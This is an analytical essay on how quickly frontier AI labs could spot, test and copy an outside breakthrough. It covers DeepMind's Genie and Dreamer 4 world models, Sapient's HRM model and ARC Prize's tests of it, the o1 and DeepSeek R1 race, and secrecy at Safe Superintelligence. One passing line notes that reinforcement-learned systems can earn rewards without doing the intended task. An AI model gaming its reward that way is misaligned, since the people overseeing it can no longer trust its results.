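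*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a successor that runs in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for a few minutes. Google opened it to some American subscribers in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). Each session could last only 60 seconds because generating a world in real time takes so much computing power, according to Mynavi News' *Google DeepMind、生成AIの次段階「ワールドモデル」を体験できる研究プロトタイプ公開* (2026).

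Genie 4 followed in late October 2026. Users can change its worlds by typing while the simulation runs, and it generates sound along with the pictures, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. A scene can stay consistent for two minutes, which the newspaper describes as double Genie 3's limit. But DeepMind claimed a "few minutes" for Genie 3, so the newspaper may be comparing Genie 4 with the 60-second cap on Project Genie. If so, the improvement over Genie 3 is smaller than reported.

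Three releases in under two years are good evidence that DeepMind can build and improve these systems. But Genie 4 depends on Google's Gemini models, which help it keep a scene realistic and coherent. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes a robotics experiment in which a Gemini model did the planning by breaking tasks into steps, and Genie 4 simulated them. People who work this way would quickly see the value of a better simulator, but they may have less practice in judging a system that doesn't need a language model.

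### How Dreamer 4 learns inside its own simulation

DeepMind's Dreamer research gives the world model a larger role, because the agent practises inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested the fourth version, Dreamer 4, on finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find one, because they must first gather materials and make a series of tools.

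Dreamer 4 trains in three phases and never plays the game during any of them. It learns from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions.

**Learning the world.** One network compresses each video frame into a short numerical summary. During training, the developers hide up to 90% of the patches in a frame and have the network reconstruct the whole picture. A second network learns to predict the next summary from the earlier ones and the player's actions. It does this by removing noise. If x₁ is the true summary and x₀ is random noise, the developers give it mixtures of the two:

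x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

Here τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the clean summary. The network must recover x₁ from the mixture. Some similar models predict the difference x₁ − x₀ instead, but Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap found that this can let small errors build up over a long video. They also train the network to remove noise in large steps, so it needs only four passes to generate a frame, compared with 64 or more for typical models of this kind. This lets it run in real time on a single H100 chip.

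**Learning from the players.** The developers next label stretches of play with one of 20 tasks. They train the model to predict the players' actions and the reward, which marks when a player completed the task. The part of the model that predicts the world isn't given the task label. Otherwise it might learn that the agent's goal changes what happens, when only the agent's actions should.

**Practising in imagination.** The agent starts from a moment in the recordings and chooses an action. The world model generates what would happen next, the agent chooses again, and the cycle repeats. The system scores these imagined sequences with the rewards it has learned to predict, and estimates the rewards that would come after each sequence ends. Training then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they didn't, while keeping the agent fairly close to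 how people play. A reward loses 0.3% of its value for each step of delay, so at 20 steps per second it loses half its value in about 12 seconds. This would make it hard for the agent to plan 20 minutes ahead, but during the test the developers gave it a sequence of intermediate tasks.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games of Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. An earlier OpenAI agent called VPT had about 100 times as much data and usually got no further than making sticks. Another agent was built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images with far more data and compute than Dreamer 4. It learned from the same Minecraft recordings but made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games. That comparison could make a sceptic take world models seriously, although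 it is an early result from a single video game.

Another experiment suggests that such a system might need few recorded actions. When the developers included the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's predictions scored 85% as high as with all the actions on one measure of picture quality, and just as high on another. It had learned about the game mostly from video without recorded actions, which is plentiful. But its short memory is a serious weakness. Its predictions draw on only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

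In the previous version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the agents learned to find diamonds by playing Minecraft themselves for 100 million steps, without human recordings. Hafner and colleagues switched to recordings because a half-trained robot can't safely practise this way in the real world.

Dreamer 4 was a small project by a frontier lab's standards. The paper has three authors, who trained models with 2 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, on 256 to 1,024 of Google's own AI chips. Labs pretrain their leading language models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Both of Dreamer 4's networks are transformers, and much of the design combines known techniques, so DeepMind's language-model engineers would already have many of the skills to make it larger, as we would expect from Alexander's argument about common ancestors.

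DeepMind also has specialists for this, including a World Models team that Hafner has led. It may not keep all of them, since The Information reports that Sherry Yang, a DeepMind staff scientist, has founded a world-model company.

### Diffusion and learning from experience

In May 2025 DeepMind also showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that generates text by diffusion. Its Genie 2 was a diffusion model too, and Dreamer 4's noise-removal method belongs to the same family. With this experience, DeepMind's staff could probably judge an outsider's advance in text diffusion quickly.

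Reinforcement learning is even more familiar, because labs use it to build reasoning models. Their engineers know how to run it on large clusters and how a system can earn rewards without doing the intended task. This knowledge would help them evaluate an agent that learned without human text, although such an agent would need a good simulator or some other source of experience. DeepMind has a longer record in reinforcement learning than any other frontier lab, but the people who did much of that work have left. Besides Silver, it has lost Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead work on the StarCraft program AlphaStar, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*.

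### What remains of neuroscience

Of the alternatives, the labs have the least to show for brain-like AI, although one might have expected DeepMind to lead it. Google DeepMind says neuroscience was among the disciplines it brought together when it started in 2010. In 2019 it still had a director of neuroscience research, Matthew Botvinick, whom *Thinking Outside the Brain* (Hartle, 2019) profiled. A theory that the brain uses a fast memory system alongside a slow one inspired experience replay, a method in which a system stores past experiences and learns from them again. DeepMind used it in an agent that reached human-level scores on dozens of Atari games in 2015.

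That example comes from Balcombe, whose undated article also describes DeepMind's current Neuroscience Lab. Kevin Miller and Zeb Kurth-Nelson lead the group, which tries to explain how people and animals behave. In one project, the researchers took a simple model of how people learn from rewards and used neural networks to fill in the parts they couldn't explain. They applied this hybrid model to data from more than 800 people playing a game and found patterns in the players' choices that simpler models had missed. The article gives no figures for the group's size or budget.

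Other work at DeepMind has a similar aim. With researchers at Harvard, it trained a neural network to control a simulated rat, and the network's activity accurately predicted brain activity in real rats making the same movements, according to The Decoder's *Virtual rat with AI-powered brain could open new field of virtual neuroscience*. Kim Stachenfeld, a DeepMind staff scientist, works on AI-inspired models of the brain and uses AI to interpret brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Kim Stachenfeld*. Google describes its own neuroscience work as mapping the brain.

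In all these projects, researchers use AI to understand brains. Byrnes's scenario depends on the reverse, using knowledge of the brain to build AI. DeepMind's neuroscientists could probably tell whether a paper's account of the cortex was biologically plausible, and its engineers could test whether the algorithm it described improved with scale. Having both groups is an advantage, but they would need to work on the problem together, and there is little sign of that in the published examples.

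A frontier lab may have a private project on brain-like learning, but the public evidence that labs are working on it is much weaker than for world models or diffusion. The lack of visible work is especially important because Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need less compute and give less warning than the other alternatives.

### Meta and the other labs

Meta's claim to understand world models rests mainly on JEPA. Its researchers released V-JEPA 2, the robot-planning model, in June 2025. LeCun, JEPA's best-known advocate, has since left. In October 2025 Meta also cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, the research lab LeCun founded, but spared the new group working on its next large models. Meta still has the published methods and some of the experience, but it is unclear how many people there still work on JEPA. A lab in this position could be close to lockout without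 having decided to abandon the field.

OpenAI has worked on related problems for years. Its VPT project produced the Minecraft recordings that Dreamer 4 learned from, and in 2024 it presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world. xAI hired researchers from Nvidia in 2025 to build world models. Anthropic is known almost entirely for language models, but it has recruited John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who worked on a very different system, AlphaFold, at DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

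Projects and hires like these show that a lab has had access to relevant skills, but not whether the people still use those skills or how much compute they get. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic may know more about the alternatives than their public work suggests, but that work is weak evidence that labs understand every serious rival to their own paradigm.

### Whether the specialists can move the compute

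A small team at a lab can shorten some stages of take-up time more than others. It will notice an outside result sooner and may be able to reproduce it without hiring anyone. But the lab hasn't decided until someone who controls the budget makes a major commitment. Five convinced researchers may not be able to persuade that person, particularly if the new project would take chips from the lab's main product.

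Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind with a doctorate in neuroscience, gave up day-to-day control of the lab in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He oversees Gemini development, frontier AI research and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to 9to5Google (2026). He can therefore move resources from Gemini to a new paradigm without negotiating with another division, but he is also responsible for Gemini's success, which gives him a strong reason to keep them there.

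Employees told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis, now Alphabet's chief scientist, no longer runs DeepMind, but he still advises its teams and works with Pichai on long-term strategy. A researcher with evidence for a brain-like system might therefore find him a sympathetic listener.

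DeepMind broke up its AlphaFold team even though the team's work had won a Nobel Prize. It reassigned most of the original authors within about a year, some of them to projects built around Gemini, and almost a quarter have left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. This is only weak evidence that language models are crowding out other research, because some of the authors moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* attributes the breakup to AlphaFold having largely done its job, with outside researchers already carrying the work forward.

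Google's recent trouble with coding is more informative, because it happened inside the paradigm the company knows best. An engineer told Nolan that Google had failed to prioritise Gemini's coding ability in 2025, while it was protecting its search business and competing with OpenAI on chat. Google took months to realise the mistake, and fixing it then became "political". A lack of expertise can't explain the delay, because Google had many people who understood language models and coding.

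Another engineer said that when something is doing badly, Google usually reorganises on a large scale and shifts compute and priorities. Cohen and Levinthal call firms reactive when they look for new approaches only after falling short on some measure of performance, such as profit or market share. A reactive lab could respond well to a rival whose products improved over several years. But Byrnes's small team might have no products, and its early results wouldn't make Gemini look any worse.

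Public accounts of the reorganisation don't show how much compute the specialists control, since neither Nolan nor The Decoder breaks down DeepMind's staff or compute by research programme. World models are expensive to run as well as to train, which makes competition for chips more likely. Goldman reports that the start-up Odyssey needs one Nvidia H200 chip, costing up to $40,000, for each person using its Odyssey 2 model through its API.

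Brain-like learning would be much cheaper to investigate if Byrnes is even roughly right about the compute. Ten specialists at $5 million a year each would cost a lab $50 million a year, a fraction of the hundreds of millions it costs to build one leading language model. If the lab also gave them a fixed allocation of chips, they could rebuild and enlarge an outsider's system without asking the Gemini team or its equivalent for permission. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that the group would have to keep doing its own research, since specialists who only read papers would gradually lose the ability to judge them.

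## How soon early evidence would reach the labs

If an outside discoverer publishes openly, a lab's specialists may hear of the result within a few days. Finding out whether it matters takes much longer, because labs see a steady flow of striking claims about new designs, and most turn out not to matter much.

### How news of outside work travels

AI researchers usually announce a result in a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, and many release their code with it. Lab staff can read both the same day, and the code often contains details that the paper leaves out. One example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving system from the Singapore start-up Sapient Intelligence. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, points out that each training step takes two passes through the model, extra computation that is visible in HRM's code but not in its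 paper.

Public benchmarks help a result stand out from thousands of other preprints. The best-known benchmark for unusual methods is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has two or three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores for their own models in 2025. People at those labs therefore have a reason to notice who else does well. The 2025 competition attracted 1,455 teams and 90 papers, and the organisers publish the winners' code.

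Conferences tend to be slower, since authors often post the preprint months before they present it. They are more useful for learning what a paper omits, such as which experiments failed. Job interviews can reveal the same things, and recruiters sometimes find people before their important work exists. According to William Chen, who founded Sapient with Guan Wang, xAI offered the two of them a multimillion-dollar package around 2023 because of an earlier language model they had released (Roytburg, 2025, *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk*). They declined because they wanted to work on a different architecture, which became HRM. A frontier lab had therefore found HRM's creators about two years before HRM appeared, but because of their earlier model.

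Investors and compute suppliers may know about unpublished work. Google, for instance, both invests in Ineffable and supplies it with compute. But these channels work best for outsiders who need a lot of money or chips. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sapient later trained a language model on 16 H100 chips in 46 hours for about $1,500. A cloud company would have no reason to notice a job of that size, and a team could pay for it without an investor. Byrnes's small group, with its ten H100s, would be just as hard to notice. If such a group also chose not to publish, the labs would have to rely on gossip and leaks.

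### How HRM works and what Sapient claimed

HRM was fully public, and other researchers tested it thoroughly, so it is a good case for seeing how long each stage takes.

The model consists of two small networks that take turns. Each has a working memory, which is a list of numbers. The fast network, L, updates its memory z_L several times while the slow network's memory z_H stays fixed. The slow network, H, then updates once. For a puzzle x, the steps are:

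z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), several times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

After two of these cycles the model produces an answer. An outer loop then feeds both memories back in so the model can improve the answer up to 16 times, and training corrects the model after every round. Each network has only four layers, but Jolicoeur-Martineau calculates that this repetition gives HRM the effective depth of a 384-layer network.

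*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents its design as an imitation of the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. But its two networks are both transformers, and they learn in the usual way, by gradually adjusting their weights. The design is therefore similar to that of today's models, and a frontier lab would already have the skills to rebuild it.

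The claimed results were remarkable for a model with 27 million parameters, about 1,000 training examples and no pretraining. HRM scored 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Wang and colleagues also claimed nearly perfect results on very hard Sudoku puzzles, but that experiment used about 3.8 million training puzzles. With 1,000, HRM solved 55% by Jolicoeur-Martineau's figures, while ordinary language models solved none.

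### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, dates the HRM paper to 8 June 2025. It published its own tests 68 days later, on 15 August, in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). By then posts about HRM on X had drawn more than 4 million views, so someone at a frontier lab had very probably seen it.

ARC Prize first ran HRM on puzzles that aren't public. HRM solved 32% of 100 puzzles from the first version of the benchmark. The testers would have expected 10% or less if the model had merely been fitted to the public puzzles, so they considered the result real and impressive for such a small system. On 120 puzzles from the harder second version, HRM scored 2%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced that version, explains that scores below 5% generally aren't meaningful.

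The testers then changed one part of the system at a time, to find out which parts produced the score.

| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | Up 13 points |
| Allow eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Roughly doubled |
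| Train only on the 400 tasks used for evaluation, without 560 others | 31%, down from 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Close to the maximum |

HRM's brain-inspired pair of networks contributed little. A transformer put in its place did almost as well, and HRM's greater use of computation may explain part of the small gap. Most of the benefit came from the outer loop, which the paper had described only briefly. The loop mattered more in training than when the model was answering.

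The fourth row changes the meaning of "1,000 examples", because HRM trains on the example grids from the same puzzles it is tested on, though never on their answers. Each puzzle has its own label, and the model learns what to do for each label. It can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data. This is much narrower than the ability to infer a rule from a few examples, which is what ARC-AGI measures in people. Another system, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, scored about 20% after training only on the puzzle it was solving.

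In October, a separate group reached a similar conclusion about the architecture. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an eight-layer fast network alone performed about as well as the original pair of fast and slow networks.

### Smaller models, then a language model

Also in October, Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, and its design does not rely on comparisons to the brain. The network keeps a current answer and a scratchpad, updates the scratchpad six times, and then revises the answer. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second. The most useful change was to correct a full cycle during training, rather than only the last steps of each cycle as in HRM. This raised TRM's Sudoku accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

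TRM won the top paper award in the 2025 ARC Prize, but it shares HRM's main weakness. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solves nothing if testers give it the wrong puzzle label, and that about 11 points of its score come from voting among many attempts.

Neither model could use language. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026), which describes another group's attempt to adapt HRM, notes that HRM began as an engine for specific puzzles. Sapient released its own language version, HRM-Text, in May 2026, eleven months after the original paper. It has 1 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues report that it competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters while using 96 to 432 times less training compute.

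Wang and colleagues' own comparisons suggest a smaller advance. They trained an ordinary transformer of the same size with the same compute and scored both models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The transformer scored 40.6% with standard training, and 53.2% when it was trained only to produce answers and could read each question as a whole rather than from left to right. Replacing the transformer with HRM raised the score to 60.7%. So about 60% of the gain came from the training method, which any lab could apply to a transformer. The comparison with larger models also leaves out the compute used to produce HRM-Text's training data, some of which other AI models had generated. A gain of 7.5 points at equal compute would still interest a lab if it persisted in larger models, but Wang and colleagues haven't tested HRM-Text above 1 billion parameters.

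Other researchers readily took up the idea. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists more than half a dozen related systems. Published papers don't show whether a frontier lab has tried the method privately, and a lab would have little reason to announce a small experiment that produced nothing useful. Absorbing the method would require far more than an experiment, and no lab has announced a major commitment to HRM.

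### A forecast that took HRM seriously

In July 2025, before ARC Prize had published its tests, a LessWrong user called testingthewaters posted *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*. The post argued that AI safety researchers were ignoring a group of methods that get more out of each piece of data and might lead to human-like continual learning. HRM was the most promising of them. It gave about a 75% chance that before 1 February 2026 somebody would release a model that met four conditions:

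- It would not adapt an existing pretrained transformer or learn from a larger model's outputs.
- It would continue or draw on this group of methods.
- It would be at least as good with language as GPT-4.
- It would have at least ten times fewer parameters than GPT-4.

The author expected it to come from a smaller lab such as Sapient, partly because HRM had beaten o3-mini-high with, by the author's estimate, 3,700 times fewer parameters and perhaps 10,000 times less data. The author thought that even if most of that advantage disappeared in a larger model, the rest would amount to a new paradigm.

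Commenters disputed the comparison. One pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaZero also had roughly 23 million parameters, so a small network that does one thing very well is nothing new. Another read the code and found that the model trained on examples from the evaluation puzzles. A third argued that if HRM worked for language, its developers would already have shown it.

A reader opened a prediction market on Manifold, *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released*, which stood at 12% and later at 9%. These probabilities aren't directly comparable to the forecast's, because the market's question was narrower and required the model to use mainly the HRM architecture. Prices this low are also imprecise, because traders who bet against an unlikely event tie up a lot of money for a small profit.

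The author became less confident after ARC Prize's analysis and the release of GPT-5, but still expected something unforeseen from this line of research. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review published on 2 January 2026, marked the forecast false, and the author replied that the deadline was still a month away. Sapient's language model came out more than three months after the deadline, and it also would not have met the conditions. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, compared with the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

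The sceptics were right about HRM, and they reached their conclusion with little effort by reading the code and comparing it with older systems. This one case doesn't show whether they would recognise a real breakthrough, since it is safe to predict that almost any new architecture will probably come to nothing. Manifold's broader follow-on market, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, also counts text diffusion. In April 2026 it stood at 27% for an advance by the end of the year.

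### Why one good result isn't enough

A lab that took every claim like HRM's seriously would waste most of its effort. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 claim in 200 is real, and that a small test passes 90% of real claims and 10% of false ones. The table follows 200,000 claims through three tests whose errors are independent.

| Tests passed | Real claims left | False claims left | Chance that a remaining claim is real |
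|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 199,000 | 0.5% |
| One | 900 | 19,900 | 4% |
| Two | 810 | 1,990 | 29% |
| Three | 729 | 199 | 79% |

Each pass multiplies the odds that a claim is real by 9, because a real claim is nine times as likely to pass as a false one. A claim that has passed one test is still very probably false, even though the test is a good one. Repeated testing also misses some discoveries, since 271 of the 1,000 real claims fail at least one test.

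Testing also takes time. If each test takes two months, the lab's confidence that the idea works reaches 4% after two months, 29% after four and 79% after six. In the earlier invented cases, the lab also needed six months to believe the evidence, and the fast discoverer won six months after the first evidence appeared. A lab that began building at 29% would save two months, but about seven in ten of the projects it started at that point would fail.

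Running all the tests at once would be faster but much more expensive. Suppose the three tests cost $50,000, $500,000 and $5 million. For every 200 claims, a lab testing in sequence would run the first test 200 times, the second about 21 times and the third about 3 times, for around $34 million. Running all three on every claim would cost $1.1 billion. A sensible lab would therefore test most claims in sequence and run all the tests at once only for a few that looked unusually good, which somebody would have to pick out early.

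Cheap methods are easier to check. ARC Prize's two scoring runs took about 22 hours in total and cost about $350, so computing time accounts for very little of the 68 days. The rest was presumably spent deciding to do the work, designing the experiments and writing them up. A frontier lab with a few free specialists could have done the same in a couple of weeks.

The bigger difficulty is getting independent tests. HRM passed the test on hidden puzzles, but that test had the same format as the public one and allowed the same practice on each puzzle's examples. Anything that produced a misleading score on one was likely to do so on the other. If false claims that pass the first test have a 50% chance of passing the second, a claim that passes both is only about 7.5% likely to be real, compared with 29% if that chance is 10%. Replacing HRM's networks with a transformer was a better second test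 because it could fail for a different reason.

### Would a real paradigm look any different?

The calculation assumes that real claims usually pass, which might not hold if early brain-like systems look like any other toy model, as Byrnes expects. A real paradigm at that stage might pass a small test only 10% of the time, the same rate as false claims in the example. The probability that a claim was real would then stay at 0.5% however many tests it passed. Even if the real paradigm passed twice as often as false ones, three passes would raise the probability to only about 4%.

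But Christiano's and Greenblatt's arguments imply that a partial version of a powerful method should beat existing methods at some tasks before the full version exists. HRM gives this some support. It was a small and incomplete system, yet it beat much larger models at a few kinds of puzzle, and a large audience knew about it within weeks.

But Byrnes's comparison with probabilistic programming already allows for a few early wins. The disagreement is about whether a real paradigm's early wins would differ from those of a specialised program or a clever training trick, and HRM's did not. Its scores in June 2025 could have been the same if it had been the first fragment of a true brain-like algorithm. Tests to find the cause of those scores lowered people's opinion of HRM, and a lab hoping to recognise a real paradigm would need to run such tests on many unpromising systems.

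The forum sceptics were also too quick to draw conclusions from the lack of a language version. One of them inferred that Sapient couldn't get one to work. Sapient eventually did, though it took eleven months and new techniques to keep training stable, and the model didn't work very well by frontier standards. A real paradigm could go through a similar period in which its developers have nothing to show in the areas that labs care about most.

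### What would count as an early sign

The following results would be hard to explain as luck, specialisation or a training trick, even in a small system:

- **A fair comparison.** The advantage remains when testers substitute a transformer and give it the same data, training method and compute. HRM largely failed this on ARC-AGI, and HRM-Text passed it by a modest margin.
- **Unfamiliar problems.** The system solves new kinds of problem from a few examples, without first training on them. HRM and TRM can't.
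- **Several fields.** The same design works for, say, language, robot control and games, with no special engineering for each.
- **Less data.** It matches an older language model after learning from far less text, none of it written by other models. One sceptic in the forum discussion said that even matching GPT-2, a model from 2019, in this way would be new.
- **Lasting memory.** It goes on learning for weeks without losing earlier skills.
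- **Growth.** Its lead over transformers holds or widens as developers make it larger.

One of these results would justify a second look, and two or three from independent groups would justify a serious project. A small team could produce most of them, and a lab with the code could check those in days or weeks. Growth takes longest to test, because it requires a series of models, each several times larger than the last. If the method needed as much compute as today's, only a frontier lab could train the largest models in the series. If Byrnes is right about the compute, the whole series would need little of it, and a lab could finish within weeks. The discoverer could work just as quickly and would have started earlier.

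## Whether an outsider could keep a discovery secret

ARC Prize could analyze HRM in detail because Sapient had published the code. If a more cautious group published nothing, the labs could rely only on leaks, though even a partial leak could help them.

A discoverer may want to hide the existence of a breakthrough, the kind of method behind it, and the recipe, meaning the details someone else would need to reproduce it. A lab that hears of a breakthrough will want to see a result before it believes the claim, and knowing the kind of method would help its specialists judge whether the result is plausible. To copy the method and run it at scale, the lab needs the recipe. It can try to work this out for itself, which is much easier if it knows what kind of method to look for.

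Buying the company is quicker because its team already knows the method. A lab could make an offer after a convincing private demonstration, without knowing how the system worked. The outsider can refuse, but people at the lab will already know there is something to find.

### How quickly industrial secrets leak

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of how quickly technical information reaches rival firms, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

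Rivals who hear about a development decision learn that a project exists, but from the details of a working product they can learn most of how to make it. The delay before details leak is shorter, but it starts later, because a firm decides to develop a product well before it has a working version. The details therefore did not necessarily leak first. If development takes three years, rivals will usually have heard about the project by the halfway point.

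In the invented cases used earlier to compare take-up time with exploitation time, a lab needed 13 months after noticing a discovery to believe it, copy it and scale it up, and the slow discoverer needed 24 months to exploit it. If news leaked after 12 months, the lab would finish one month behind the slow discoverer. If it leaked after 18, the lab would finish seven months behind. Buying the team would be fast enough if the news leaked after 12 months, but not if it leaked after 18. Leaks at the speed Mansfield found would therefore give labs a reasonable chance against a slow discoverer, but none against one who needed only six months.

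Rivals may also take a long time to use what they know. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out* measures the spread of ideas by how long one organisation's work takes to cite another's. Between firms, the typical lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Secrecy can't explain the lag for science, since the papers were already public. The citing researchers had to read the work, build on it and publish their own results. AI researchers often do all this within months, so the lags in AI are probably much shorter.

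Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed how much firms trust secrecy. They asked 650 research managers in 130 industries to rate secrecy and other ways of protecting an innovation on a seven-point scale.

| Protection | Average rating for new processes | Average rating for new products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Being first | 5.1 | 5.4 |

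Managers preferred secrecy to patents for processes, which a firm can keep inside its own factory, but preferred patents for products, which rivals can buy and take apart. But in a 1994 survey by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, managers rated secrecy higher for products as well, considering it effective for about half of their product innovations and patents for only about a third.

A training method is more like a process than a product. People who use a finished model can't see how its developers trained it, which is a reason to expect secrecy to work fairly well in AI. But the recipe for an AI system consists largely of ideas and code, and researchers who change jobs can remember the ideas. The old studies also covered established firms, most of which had suppliers and customers, so they are a better guide to a large neolab than to ten people with a few chips.

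### What OpenAI hid about o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It showed users a summary of the model's reasoning but not the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It also kept the training recipe secret.

But OpenAI's announcement disclosed the kind of method it had used, which was large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason in written steps. OpenAI reported that results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason, and it published a few examples of the full reasoning.

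Some of this had already leaked. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some staff saw as a possible breakthrough. In July 2024 it reported that the project, by then renamed Strawberry, was aimed at reasoning and resembled a published Stanford method in which a model learns from its own successful solutions. Rivals therefore had ten months' warning that OpenAI might have a breakthrough, and for the last two of those months they could know roughly what it was.

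The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after o1's preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, it published the finished model, R1, with the weights and a paper explaining the training.

DeepSeek already had a strong language model to start from, and much of the training method too. In February 2024 it had published a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which it used for mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. Its advantage is

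A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This method uses the group's average to estimate how well an answer should do, while other common methods need a second large network for that.

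DeepSeek still had to find out how much else the model needed. Many people outside OpenAI guessed that o1 relied on searching through alternative steps or on a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither had worked well. It trained an experimental version mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without any worked examples of reasoning. That model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then added examples to make the reasoning easier to read.

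Hiding the recipe therefore gave OpenAI a lead of about four months over DeepSeek. An outsider with a new paradigm might gain much more, because R1 was still a transformer, which DeepSeek's engineers already knew how to train. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. That may have helped DeepSeek build R1, but rivals couldn't do the same to an outsider with no product.

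The four months are also counted from a public launch. If OpenAI had its first evidence by the time Reuters reported on Q*, R1 arrived at least 14 months after that evidence. If a group never launched anything, its rivals would have no moment like September 2024, when everyone could see that the method worked.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, whom NVIDIA (2026) credits with leading the research behind o1, has since tried to hide much more. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. SSI states on its website that it has one goal and one product, but gives no technical details.

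Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has tried to keep even small details secret. In 2025 it discouraged staff from mentioning the company on LinkedIn and made job candidates leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. SSI had about 20 employees then and has roughly 50 now. By 14 November 2026, after 29 months in operation, it had released no model, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

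Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's, with early signs of promise. In a November 2025 interview he argued that today's models generalise far worse than people do, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). This suggests that SSI is working on generalisation, but so are many other researchers. SSI's architecture and training method are still officially unknown, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*.

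The main leaks came from investors in August 2026. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another of its investors, then posted that he had gained access to what would be the year's most important model, but did not name it. Around the same time, the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on a rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* combined these claims and described a model that updates its weights as it reads a document.

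No launch followed. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model* (2026) cut its probability that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% in August to 8%, and then to 5% by mid-November. A rival that believed the August rumours would have had the wrong date and an unconfirmed description. It might have been right to look harder at continual learning, but the rumours would not have helped it work out how to reproduce the method.

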